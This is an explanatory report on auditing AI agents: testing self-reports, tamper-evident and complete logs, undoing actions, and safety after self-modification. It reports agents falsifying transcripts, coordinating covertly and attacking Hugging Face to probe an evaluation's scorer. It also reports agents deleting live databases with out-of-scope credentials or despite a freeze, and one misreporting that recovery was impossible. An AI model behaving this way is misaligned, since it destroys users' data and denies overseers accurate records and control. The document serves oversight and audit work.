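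Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much better evidence than the July disclosure, because the search was far wider and detected all the known cases. However, four cases are too few to show that the search rarely misses incidents, and a Claude model was judging the conduct of other Claude models. An outsider could test the method by planting disguised incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

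The Mythos 5 incident was easier to check from outside because the AI Security Institute had run the test and held the transcripts. The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day, but they had shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent investigations. The institute also gave METR access for an independent review.

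### What would make self-reports count

Self-reports become usable evidence when someone has measured how often they are wrong. Suppose testers give the payment agent 200 tasks, secretly arrange for it to break a payment rule in 100 of them, and ask after each task whether it broke a rule. If it admits 80 of the 100 violations and makes no false admissions, a denial has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. An auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent broke a rule on a real task could lower that estimate to about 2% after a denial.

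That figure holds only under certain conditions:

- The test violations resemble real ones, including those that the agent would have a reason to hide.
- The developer has not trained the agent on the auditor's questions or rewarded it for reassuring answers.
- An outsider asks the questions and keeps all the answers, so that nobody can publish only the favourable ones.
- The testers repeat the measurement after any change to the model or harness.

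Developers' documents also need checking against outside tests. Before a test, a developer could publish its predictions, such as the share of forged invoices that its agent will refuse, and let the tester publish the result. Over many tests, buyers would learn how far to trust that developer's figures on matters they cannot check.

Until someone has measured these error rates, a company can treat an agent's admissions and denials differently. If the payment agent reports that it may have paid a forged invoice, the company should stop payments to the supplier named on it and investigate. If the agent reports that every invoice was genuine, the company should still compare the invoices with its purchase orders.

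## Whether records can show what an agent did and did not do

A company can check its payment agent's statements against purchase orders because the agent did not write the orders. Many records of agents' actions are not independent in this way. The harness that runs the agent usually also writes the log, and an auditor who arrives months later may have no other record.

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it has an entry for every relevant event. Standard cryptography can protect a log's integrity but cannot show that the log is complete.

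### Hash chains and checkpoints

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different text that gives it too. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose the payment agent's log for one day has three entries, shown here with made-up, shortened fingerprints:

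| Entry | Payment | Previous entry's fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £400 to Ash | none | 3f9 |
| 2 | £900 to Birch | 3f9 | a41 |
| 3 | £250 to Cedar | a41 | 7c2 |

At the end of the day, the company sends 7c2 to an outside auditor, who keeps it as a checkpoint.

If someone later changes £900 to £300, entry 2 gets a new fingerprint, say e05, which doesn't match the a41 stored in entry 3. The culprit could put e05 into entry 3, but that would change entry 3's own fingerprint, which would no longer match the auditor's 7c2. Without the checkpoint, the culprit could rebuild the whole chain and nobody could tell from the log.

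Suppose the agent also paid £700 to Dale that day, but the harness never logged it. The log still has the same three entries and fingerprints, and the last fingerprint still matches the checkpoint. The chain exposes only changes to existing entries, so it cannot expose an event that was never logged.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that groups events into batches, combines their fingerprints in pairs until one remains, and uses that one to compute a checkpoint, which it publishes on a blockchain. An auditor can then confirm that an event belongs to a batch of 100 using seven other fingerprints, without reading the other 99 events. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting version of the history, with no false alarms. The paper explicitly excludes completeness of the log from the system's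 goals. The system also cannot guarantee that new entries are true if an attacker controls the computer that writes them.

### A harness that wrote false logs

Zhao and colleagues cite *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a hash chain detects records that are false when written. The experiment gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own log and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. All 28 logs passed the hash-chain check.

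The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started and the files it changed. Comparing the log with the ledger exposed all 28 falsehoods, because the ledger contained the 14 missing replies and none of the 14 invented sentences.

The hash chain missed the 28 falsehoods because the harness computed the fingerprints after deciding what to write, and it would have missed any number of them for the same reason. The ledger had a perfect score, but the researchers knew in advance what was false, so they ran harder tests, applying the checks to one unfamiliar log at a time. In 84 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, under rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. The check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, which by the 3/n rule puts its false-alarm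 rate below about 4%.

An earlier test shows that the rules need tuning for each log format. The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it allowed only the exceptions the researchers named in advance. After they added more exceptions, it wrongly flagged one.

Logs can also have gaps even when nobody is hiding anything. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, SWE-agent's logs were missing tool calls in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

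Careful reading often fails to reveal that a log has been altered. Researchers changed one place in each of 115 logs, and Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, three per log and deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

An outside ledger can also record false information. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received the result, so the ledger's copy of the messages contained the false result. But the ledger also held the exit code that the test program returned to the operating system, which revealed the change in all 11 runs in which the software test had failed. An auditor may therefore need outside records of an action's effects as well as of the agent's messages.

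### Why an agent's own records are not enough

Zhao and colleagues prove that this weakness does not depend on the quality of the cryptography or the reader. For example, an auditor might have only the agent's own log to check the claim that a person approved every email the agent sent.

1. The agent may have sent emails A and B, both with approval, and logged both. The claim is then true.
2. Alternatively, it may have sent A, B and an unapproved email C, and left C out of the log. The claim is then false.
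3. The auditor receives the same two entries either way, with the same signatures, fingerprints and checkpoint.
4. Any rule that reaches a verdict from those entries must give the same verdict in both cases.
5. "Supported" is wrong if the agent sent C, and "contradicted" is wrong if it did not. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "undecidable".

A mail gateway that the agent cannot alter or bypass would distinguish the two cases, because its log would list C if the agent sent it. That entry would show that the agent sent C, but not whether anyone had approved it. To contradict the claim, the auditor would also need a complete, independent record of approvals with no approval for C.

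The agent's log here also doesn't help an auditor who accepts some risk of error, because it would be the same in both cases and so has a likelihood ratio of 1. The proof assumes that the agent may omit actions from the log but never invents them. The altered harness in the aider experiment broke this assumption, but the result would still hold, because allowing invented actions would only add histories that fit the same log.

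Zhao and colleagues set three conditions on evidence about agents:

- Coverage: evidence from outside the audited party's control must rule out unrecorded violations. An independent record of every action in scope can do this.
- Authorisation: if the policy requires a person's approval, an independent record must show that the approval covered the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient and the attached file.
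- Completeness beyond integrity: the auditor must test whether the log is complete, however well signatures and hash chains protect its entries.

Accountants test for completeness by tracing transactions from outside sources, such as a customer's confirmation, into a company's books. An agent's log has no outside source to check it against unless someone builds one. A gateway's log can be accurate and still miss an email that the agent sent another way. The completeness condition adds little logically to the coverage condition, but it matters in practice because suppliers offer signed logs as audit trails. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

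### A claim that a person approves every email

Zhao and colleagues apply the conditions to a constructed case about an invented firm.

The firm's agent summarises client documents and emails them. The firm says that "a person approves every external email". This statement doesn't specify a policy version, period or records, so Zhao and colleagues rewrite it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7.

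Under P-7, the firm's authorisation server must hold a grant, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. One grant can cover several documents for the same recipient, because having to click for each email could encourage the person to approve without thinking. The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments.

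Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server lists grants, and the mail gateway lists deliveries. The case has five evidence states:

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the file, and the server shows an earlier approval | This email met P-7, but the March claim still needs every other email checked |
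| C | The gateway delivered another email. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | No surviving record shows a grant for a third email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because the account is shared and someone else may have sent it |

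In state C, the user may well have wanted to send the email. The verdict establishes only that the approval that P-7 requires did not exist. The agent's interface wrote the chat confirmation, so accepting it would mean trusting the agent's own account of whether it had approval.

State D is a failure of record-keeping, and the auditor should report it separately from violations of P-7. State E shows that an independent record must also identify who acted. The firm could make this possible by having the gateway record which program sent each email, or by giving the agent an account that nobody else can use.

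### METR's investigation of about 1,200 agents

Real incidents leave far more records than this, and some of those records may be false. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with agents it meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened.

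They had a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they reconstructed the order of events, how the agents divided the work and what reasons the agents gave. They concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

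With two sources, the investigators could also test whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about six percentage points at 90%. The sample also came from one board, so it could not measure communication elsewhere. METR found evidence of such communication, which it believes was a small minority of the total.

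The investigators found it harder to establish the integrity of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained actions that the agents had deliberately misrepresented. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they could not rule out better falsifications that left no trace. The agents did not write the transcripts, but some had interfered with the system that carried out their commands, so the transcripts reproduced false information, much as the outside ledger in *Hearsay* did when the harness changed a test result.

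Agents also tried to edit or delete messages on the board, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed. By July 19, however, agents had gained administrator access to the computers running the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until July 20. A checkpoint from July 13, held by an outside party, would have exposed any later changes to the messages under investigation.

OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could see. It chose the dates in scope, supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by whether the agent had used the board. METR took no payment for the work. It states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's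 conclusions.

### Logging duties and draft standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some forms of biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I.

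High-risk systems already on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The logs required by the EU AI Act must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

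Article 12 does not specify who must write the logs or which records would settle a given claim. So a company could probably meet the duty with a log that nobody can check for omissions.

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues found similar gaps in draft standards. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, covers documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it doesn't specify where to document an agent's approval gates. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has a working-group draft on agent identity called AIMS. It replaced *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) in September.

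AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which helps reveal altered records but doesn't ensure that every action was recorded. It also states that a confirmation in an agent's own interface does not by itself count as authorisation. Its minimum log fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so an auditor could learn from them that the agent sent an email but not where it went.

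Another IETF draft, on records of agent execution, comes closer to meeting the three conditions. It calls for evidence that makes omissions detectable and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. These documents are all drafts, and none creates a legal duty.

### Cost, volume and privacy

Protecting a log adds little delay, storage or expense. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 microseconds and 512 extra bytes per event, and estimated the cost of blockchain checkpoints at $2.30 per 100,000 events. At those rates, a million events would need about half a gigabyte of extra storage and $23 in fees. An outside ledger needs more storage. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues found that it had to hold at least 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, and their own version held 2.78 times as much.

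Reading the records can be expensive. METR's investigators used about $400,000 of free AI credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of text), so the investigators had to rely on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as missing a large part of the data for one draft chart. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had given it misleading results.

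An auditor checking a narrow claim can avoid most of this work. For example, a program can check a list of payments against a bank statement without interpreting an agent's reasoning. METR needed the transcripts because it was asking how and why the agents acted.

More detailed logs also hold more private information. An agent's log may contain client documents, medical details or passwords, and a second record creates another copy to protect. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the independent record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage time. For the email claim, the gateway can store an attachment's fingerprint instead of the attachment.

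Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the full content of each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. The protection is weaker if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, which opens every event in it. Their system also leaves out models' written reasoning, partly for privacy. An investigator who relied on the system could establish which command an agent ran but would not have the kind of written reasoning that METR used.

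### Rewriting "logs everything"

A claim that the payment agent logged every payment in March is auditable but covers only one kind of action. To get closer to "everything", the company could claim that the agent's log for March has a correct entry for every payment, outgoing email and change to the supplier database that the agent made. It would also fix these terms before the auditor reads any records:

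| Element | What the company specifies |
|---|---|
| Policy | Version 3 of the logging policy. Each entry gives the time, a reference number and the details that determine the effect: amount and payee, recipient and attachment fingerprint, or the old and new database values |
| Scope | All payments, outgoing emails and supplier-database changes from March 1 to March 31 through the agent's accounts, which nobody else can use |
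| Records and writers | The agent's log, which the harness writes and whose daily checkpoint the auditor holds; the bank's statement; the mail gateway's delivery log; the database server's change log |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if a complete outside record shows an action with no correct entry, or lacks an action that the log lists. Supported if the outside records are complete, they match the log in both directions, and the auditor has established that the agent had no other way to pay, send email or change the database. Otherwise undecidable, and the auditor names the missing evidence |

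In this version, the company claims only that the agent logged its actions, so the auditor does not need a record of approvals. If the company also claimed that a person approved every payment, the auditor would need an independent record of each approval, including the amount and payee.

The new claim covers much less than "everything". It leaves out the files the agent read and the drafts it deleted, because none of these outside systems records them. To include them, the company would first have to record file access somewhere that neither the agent nor its harness can alter.

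## Whether an agent's actions can be undone

With a complete log, a company can find out that its payment agent overwrote a supplier's bank details last Tuesday. Whether anyone can restore the old details depends on who saved them and what has happened since.

A developer who says that an agent "can undo its actions" could mean three different things:

- Someone can reverse the agent's effects on the world, for instance by restoring the bank details. The evidence is a successful restoration on the kind of system that the agent changed.
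- The agent can return to an earlier state, with its context, memory and working files as they were at a saved checkpoint. The evidence is a comparison with the checkpoint and a test of what the agent does next.
- The company can withdraw the agent from service. The evidence is a rehearsed stop that reaches every copy and scheduled task.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can leave its effects on the outside world in place. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes what an agent knows, which an operator can always cut back, from what it has changed outside. Suppose an agent pays a supplier £400 and loses its connection before the bank confirms. If an operator returns it to a checkpoint from before the payment, it has no record of having paid and may pay again. The bank's duplicate check may not catch the second payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026)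 points out that a restored agent may send a slightly different request that the server treats as new. Before paying again, the agent should ask the bank whether the original payment went through.

*AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context and environment together and keeps information from the failed attempt, which prevents some repeated mistakes. But a checkpoint of the agent's own environment doesn't include outside systems such as a bank, so restoring it doesn't reverse a payment. Stopping the agent also leaves earlier effects in place, and it can leave a job half done, with a payment sent and the invoice still marked unpaid.

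Researchers have paid little attention to any kind of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, permission to write it back unaided, and no outsider who has seen or relied on the change. A log entry that reads "bank details changed" does not meet the first requirement because it omits the old details. If a payment has already gone to the new account, the third requirement is not met, and restoring the old details will not bring the money back.

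Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. The examples below come from tools that they tested.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading rows from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Saving a snapshot of a project in Git, a version-control system | Act, then notify someone |
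| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, knowable cost | Creating a database table, since deleting it can leave an empty internal table behind | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes selected for the next Git snapshot | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Running a command that changes database records, with no saved copy | Never act alone |

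The class depends on the setting as well as the tool. The company can move a database change to a lower class if it saves the old records before the command runs. A backup does not lower the class of a disclosure, because people who have read the information still know it. Any tool that nobody has classified counts as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers, placing 333 in R0 and 115 of the other 203 (57%) in R4. The labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and they do not measure how often real actions are irreversible.

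A review gave reason to be cautious about the labels. Sufi examined 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 (51%) matched the draft labels, 67 were higher and six were lower. The largest disagreement was over R1, the class that matters most to a developer who advertises an undo function. Sufi kept one of the 31 tools labeled R1 in that class and moved the other 30 to classes that are harder to undo. The review was not independent, since Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system proposed them.

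Toolmakers' labels are no substitute for this classification. Many tools carry hints, such as "read-only", under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. For 118 of the 481 tools that Waghmare and Sufi could compare, the hints implied a different class from the draft label. Ten tools in R4 carried read-only hints. Either label could be wrong, but the hints cannot show whether an action can be compensated for.

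### Restorations that destroy later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery procedures work. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph of it. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A merge, which compares the saved original with both edits, removed the agent's change and kept the colleague's in all four. When both edits affected the same line, the merge made no change and left the conflict for a person to resolve. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time in this case too.

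A database test had a similar result. Deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to its exact starting state, but it also destroyed a row that someone else had since added. An auditor who only compared the starting and final states would have recorded a success. A recovery test therefore has to include changes that other people make after the agent acts, and check that those changes survive.

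Even closing a browser tab can be fully undone only in some cases, depending on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in a rich-text editor.

These tests can disprove a general claim that an undo command works, but they cannot show how often recovery succeeds in practice. Waghmare and Sufi chose cases to probe particular claims and used small artificial files and databases. Other people's edits always came before the rollback began, so the tests don't cover edits made during it. The researchers also did not measure whether using the classes reduces harm.

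### Compensation and sagas

Many business actions have no exact inverse, so companies compensate for them instead. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this, called a saga. A saga splits a long job into short steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed work in reverse order.

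Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and then fails to find a hire car. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, and the airline charges a £50 cancellation fee. The traveller again has no bookings but is £50 poorer, and nobody else could buy the seat while it was booked.

Some agent systems now work this way. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions when it plans the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that another such system, Planarian, depends on those actions existing and succeeding. If the hotel refuses to cancel, the saga is left only partly undone. An auditor should therefore also test what happens when a compensating action fails.

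Zhai and colleagues prove that a better model or planner cannot avoid these losses. If a user changes the request after the agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the new one, someone must absorb the loss from compensating for it. If the action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully meet the new request. The proof follows directly from the definitions, but it means in practice that developers can reduce these losses only by changing the tools or postponing the steps that are hard to undo.

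### One email in a five-step task

Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio:

ρ = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) ÷ (all tools available for the task).

Consider an agent that updates a customer's price, using a different tool for each step:

| Step | How to undo it |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the contract | Nothing to undo |
| 2. Create a file with the new price | Delete the file |
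| 3. Change the price in the company's database | Write the old price back |
| 4. Email the new price to the customer | No exact inverse |
| 5. Mark the task as done | Remove the mark |

Four of the five tools qualify, so ρ is 0.8. The company still cannot return to where it started, because the customer has the email even if the company restores the file and the database. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a sequence the score of its weakest step. If the four steps that can be undone score 1 and the email scores 0, the whole task scores 0.

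Zhai and colleagues call the email compensable because the company can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put deliberate delivery to an outsider in R4. The email's contents and the recipient's response matter more than the label. A correction may be enough for a wrong price if the customer has not acted on it, but not for a confidential file.

The ratio also counts tools rather than steps, so it stays at 0.8 even if the agent sends 20 emails. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n steps will contain at least (1 − ρ)n hard-to-undo actions on average. This follows only if the tools that take such actions make up at least as large a share of the agent's steps as they do of its toolset. An agent that only reads contracts takes no hard-to-undo actions. The ratio can help a developer compare toolsets, but an auditor needs the list of actions the agent took.

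If the email were sent last, the whole task could still be undone until then, and a person or an outside gate could check it before the email went out. Blocking every action that has no recovery path is a cruder solution. Kang and colleagues tested a gate that does this with six models on three kinds of customer-service work, and average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations. Those scores measure completed work, not how much harm the gate prevented.

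### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a software development platform. The agent deleted his live database during a freeze meant to prevent changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

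The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his July 19 account quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Much of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts. Whether the agent was lying or mistaken, its incorrect statement about the rollback was not based on a recovery attempt. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged it. If he had believed the agent and started rebuilding the database by hand, he could have lost work that he later recovered.

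Masad said Replit would separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. Separating the databases guards against the deletion itself, while a better rollback system helps only after data has been deleted.

### When the backups disappear too

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by using an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume, which took nine seconds.

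The hosting company, Railway, kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared too. PocketOS's most recent remaining backup was three months old. The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane helped rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Recovering the data could not undo the disruption that Saturday. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company also keeps disaster backups at another site.

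Whether a customer could undo a deletion depended on how they made it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer who had lost a volume on April 13 asked for help, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent. Another customer later asked for the same recovery as PocketOS after deleting data from inside a database. Railway replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that its safeguard covered deleted volumes, a different situation.

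In February 2026, before the similar PocketOS case, Claude Code destroyed the database of an online course platform and all its visible snapshots, which together held two and a half years of students' work. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the platform's owner, alexeyondata, describes how Amazon's cloud service found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

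Deleted work sometimes cannot be recovered. In October, the finished edit of a Swedish television series was deleted and the backup system failed, so the producers had to recut the season from raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributes the deletion to an AI agent, citing a newspaper's sources, but the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor".

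### What evidence would verify the claim

In all three database cases, the data was recoverable, although the first information available suggested otherwise. That information came from the agent in the Replit case and from the hosting company's own interface in the other two. Claims that an action is irreversible therefore need checking as much as claims that it is reversible. Four kinds of evidence would help to check them.

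**Independent backups.** The agent must not be able to delete or alter the backups. To check this, an auditor can list the accounts that have permission to do so, then try to delete a test backup with the agent's credentials. The backups should also survive the loss of the main provider. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund worth $124 billion, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that a third-party backup saved the data. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a smaller case, in which Claude deleted a year of a law professor's lecture notes while renumbering pages, and Dropbox saved them.

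Independence conflicts with Waghmare and Sufi's requirement that the actor be able to restore the earlier state without help. An agent that can restore everything may also be able to destroy it. One solution is to let the agent read backups but not change them. Another is to leave restoration to a person, in which case the company should not claim that the agent can undo its own actions.

After the February deletion, the course platform's owner set up a nightly recovery drill. A program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and then counts the rows in one table. If 60 drills succeed, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 5%, assuming the nights are independent. But counting rows in one table does not reveal damage elsewhere, and the drill does not test whether a backup would survive an attack on the whole account.

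A drill should measure how much recent work is lost as well as how long the restoration takes. On the course platform, the snapshot was taken at 2 a.m. and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m., so up to 21 hours of work could be missing. The drill should also include a colleague's later edit, so the auditor can check whether the restoration preserves it.

A list of irreversible actions should cover everything the agent's accounts can do, including through tokens it might find, and state how long each action can be undone. It should include actions that look harmless, since even a request for a web page can send private data to an outsider. Using recordings of earlier agent runs, Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats such requests as possible leaks. It would have paused the relevant action in all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 for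 a rule that asks for approval only before changes. The stricter rule would have added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

To test whether an agent that pays invoices can be stopped safely, the tester should stop it in the middle of a payment rather than between tasks. Staff then compare the bank statement with the invoices, finish or reverse the incomplete work, and restart the agent from a checkpoint. The test fails if the agent pays the same invoice twice.

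### Rewriting "can undo its actions"

For the payment agent, the company could make this claim: "For 24 hours after each change that the agent made to the supplier database in March, our staff could restore the old value within 30 minutes, provided that we had not paid or emailed that supplier since the change." It would fix the following terms in advance:

- **Policy.** Version 1 of the recovery policy requires the database server to save the old value before each change. Restoring it must not alter anyone's later work. If someone has since changed the same value, staff must leave it alone and resolve the conflict by hand.
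- **Scope.** The claim covers all the agent's changes to the supplier database from March 1 to March 31, except those followed within 24 hours by a payment or email to the same supplier, or by another change to the same value. Payments and emails are on the company's list of actions that it does not claim to undo.
- **Records and writers.** The database server writes the change log, the bank writes the statement, and the mail gateway writes the delivery log. The backups sit in an account that the agent cannot write to. The auditor records the results and times of the tests.
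- **Decision rule.** For each change in scope, the auditor rebuilds the database as it stood 24 hours later and has staff run the recovery procedure on that copy. One missing old value, late restoration or loss of later work contradicts the claim. The claim is supported if the records are complete, every restoration succeeds, and the auditor has confirmed that staff had the same permissions on the live database throughout March. Otherwise, it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing evidence.

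The company needs a separate claim for payments. It can promise to request a refund within a day of finding a mistake, and an auditor can check the dates of those requests. Whether the money comes back depends on the supplier, so the company cannot promise that it will.

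## Whether evidence of safety survives self-modification

If the payment agent has changed itself since an auditor tested it in March, the March results describe a version that is no longer running. How far those results still apply depends on how much self-modification changes an agent's safety in practice, which researchers have begun to measure.

### Measured losses of safety

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested agents that had improved themselves by retraining their weights, gathering memories, making tools, or rearranging the steps of their work. Most of the agents were only trying to get better at ordinary tasks such as coding.

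| What the agent changed | Measure | Before | After | After an attempted fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Weights | Safe responses to harmful requests, one model | Higher than after the fix | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Tools | Unsafe outcomes in later tasks | No comparison | 65.5% | Not tested |

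The memory result came from a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on a set of real software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had learned, while its weights stayed the same. With those summaries in its context, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, or about 34 times as many. A quarter of requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the drop in refusals overstates the rise in harmful output.

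An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memories. In 40 hand-written cases, Shao and colleagues gave leading models records of past actions and the ratings they had earned. On average, the models copied a highly rated habit against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no records. Telling the models to treat the records as references rather than rules reduced the rate to 51.4%.

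The workflow result shows how a harmless-looking change can reduce safety. A program optimised a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds and produced a design in which the agent makes three independent attempts and combines them. Nothing in that design concerns safety, but the final step tended to favour more detailed answers, which were often more harmful when the request was for malicious code.

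In the tool tests, an agent might write a tool to unpack an archive and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. The 65.5% is an average over eight models and doesn't compare results before and after, so an agent that wrote a new tool each time might make some of the same mistakes. Agents were also poor at vetting outside tools. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best model rejected only 7.3% of them. With an instruction to check for safety beforehand, that rate rose to 69.0%.

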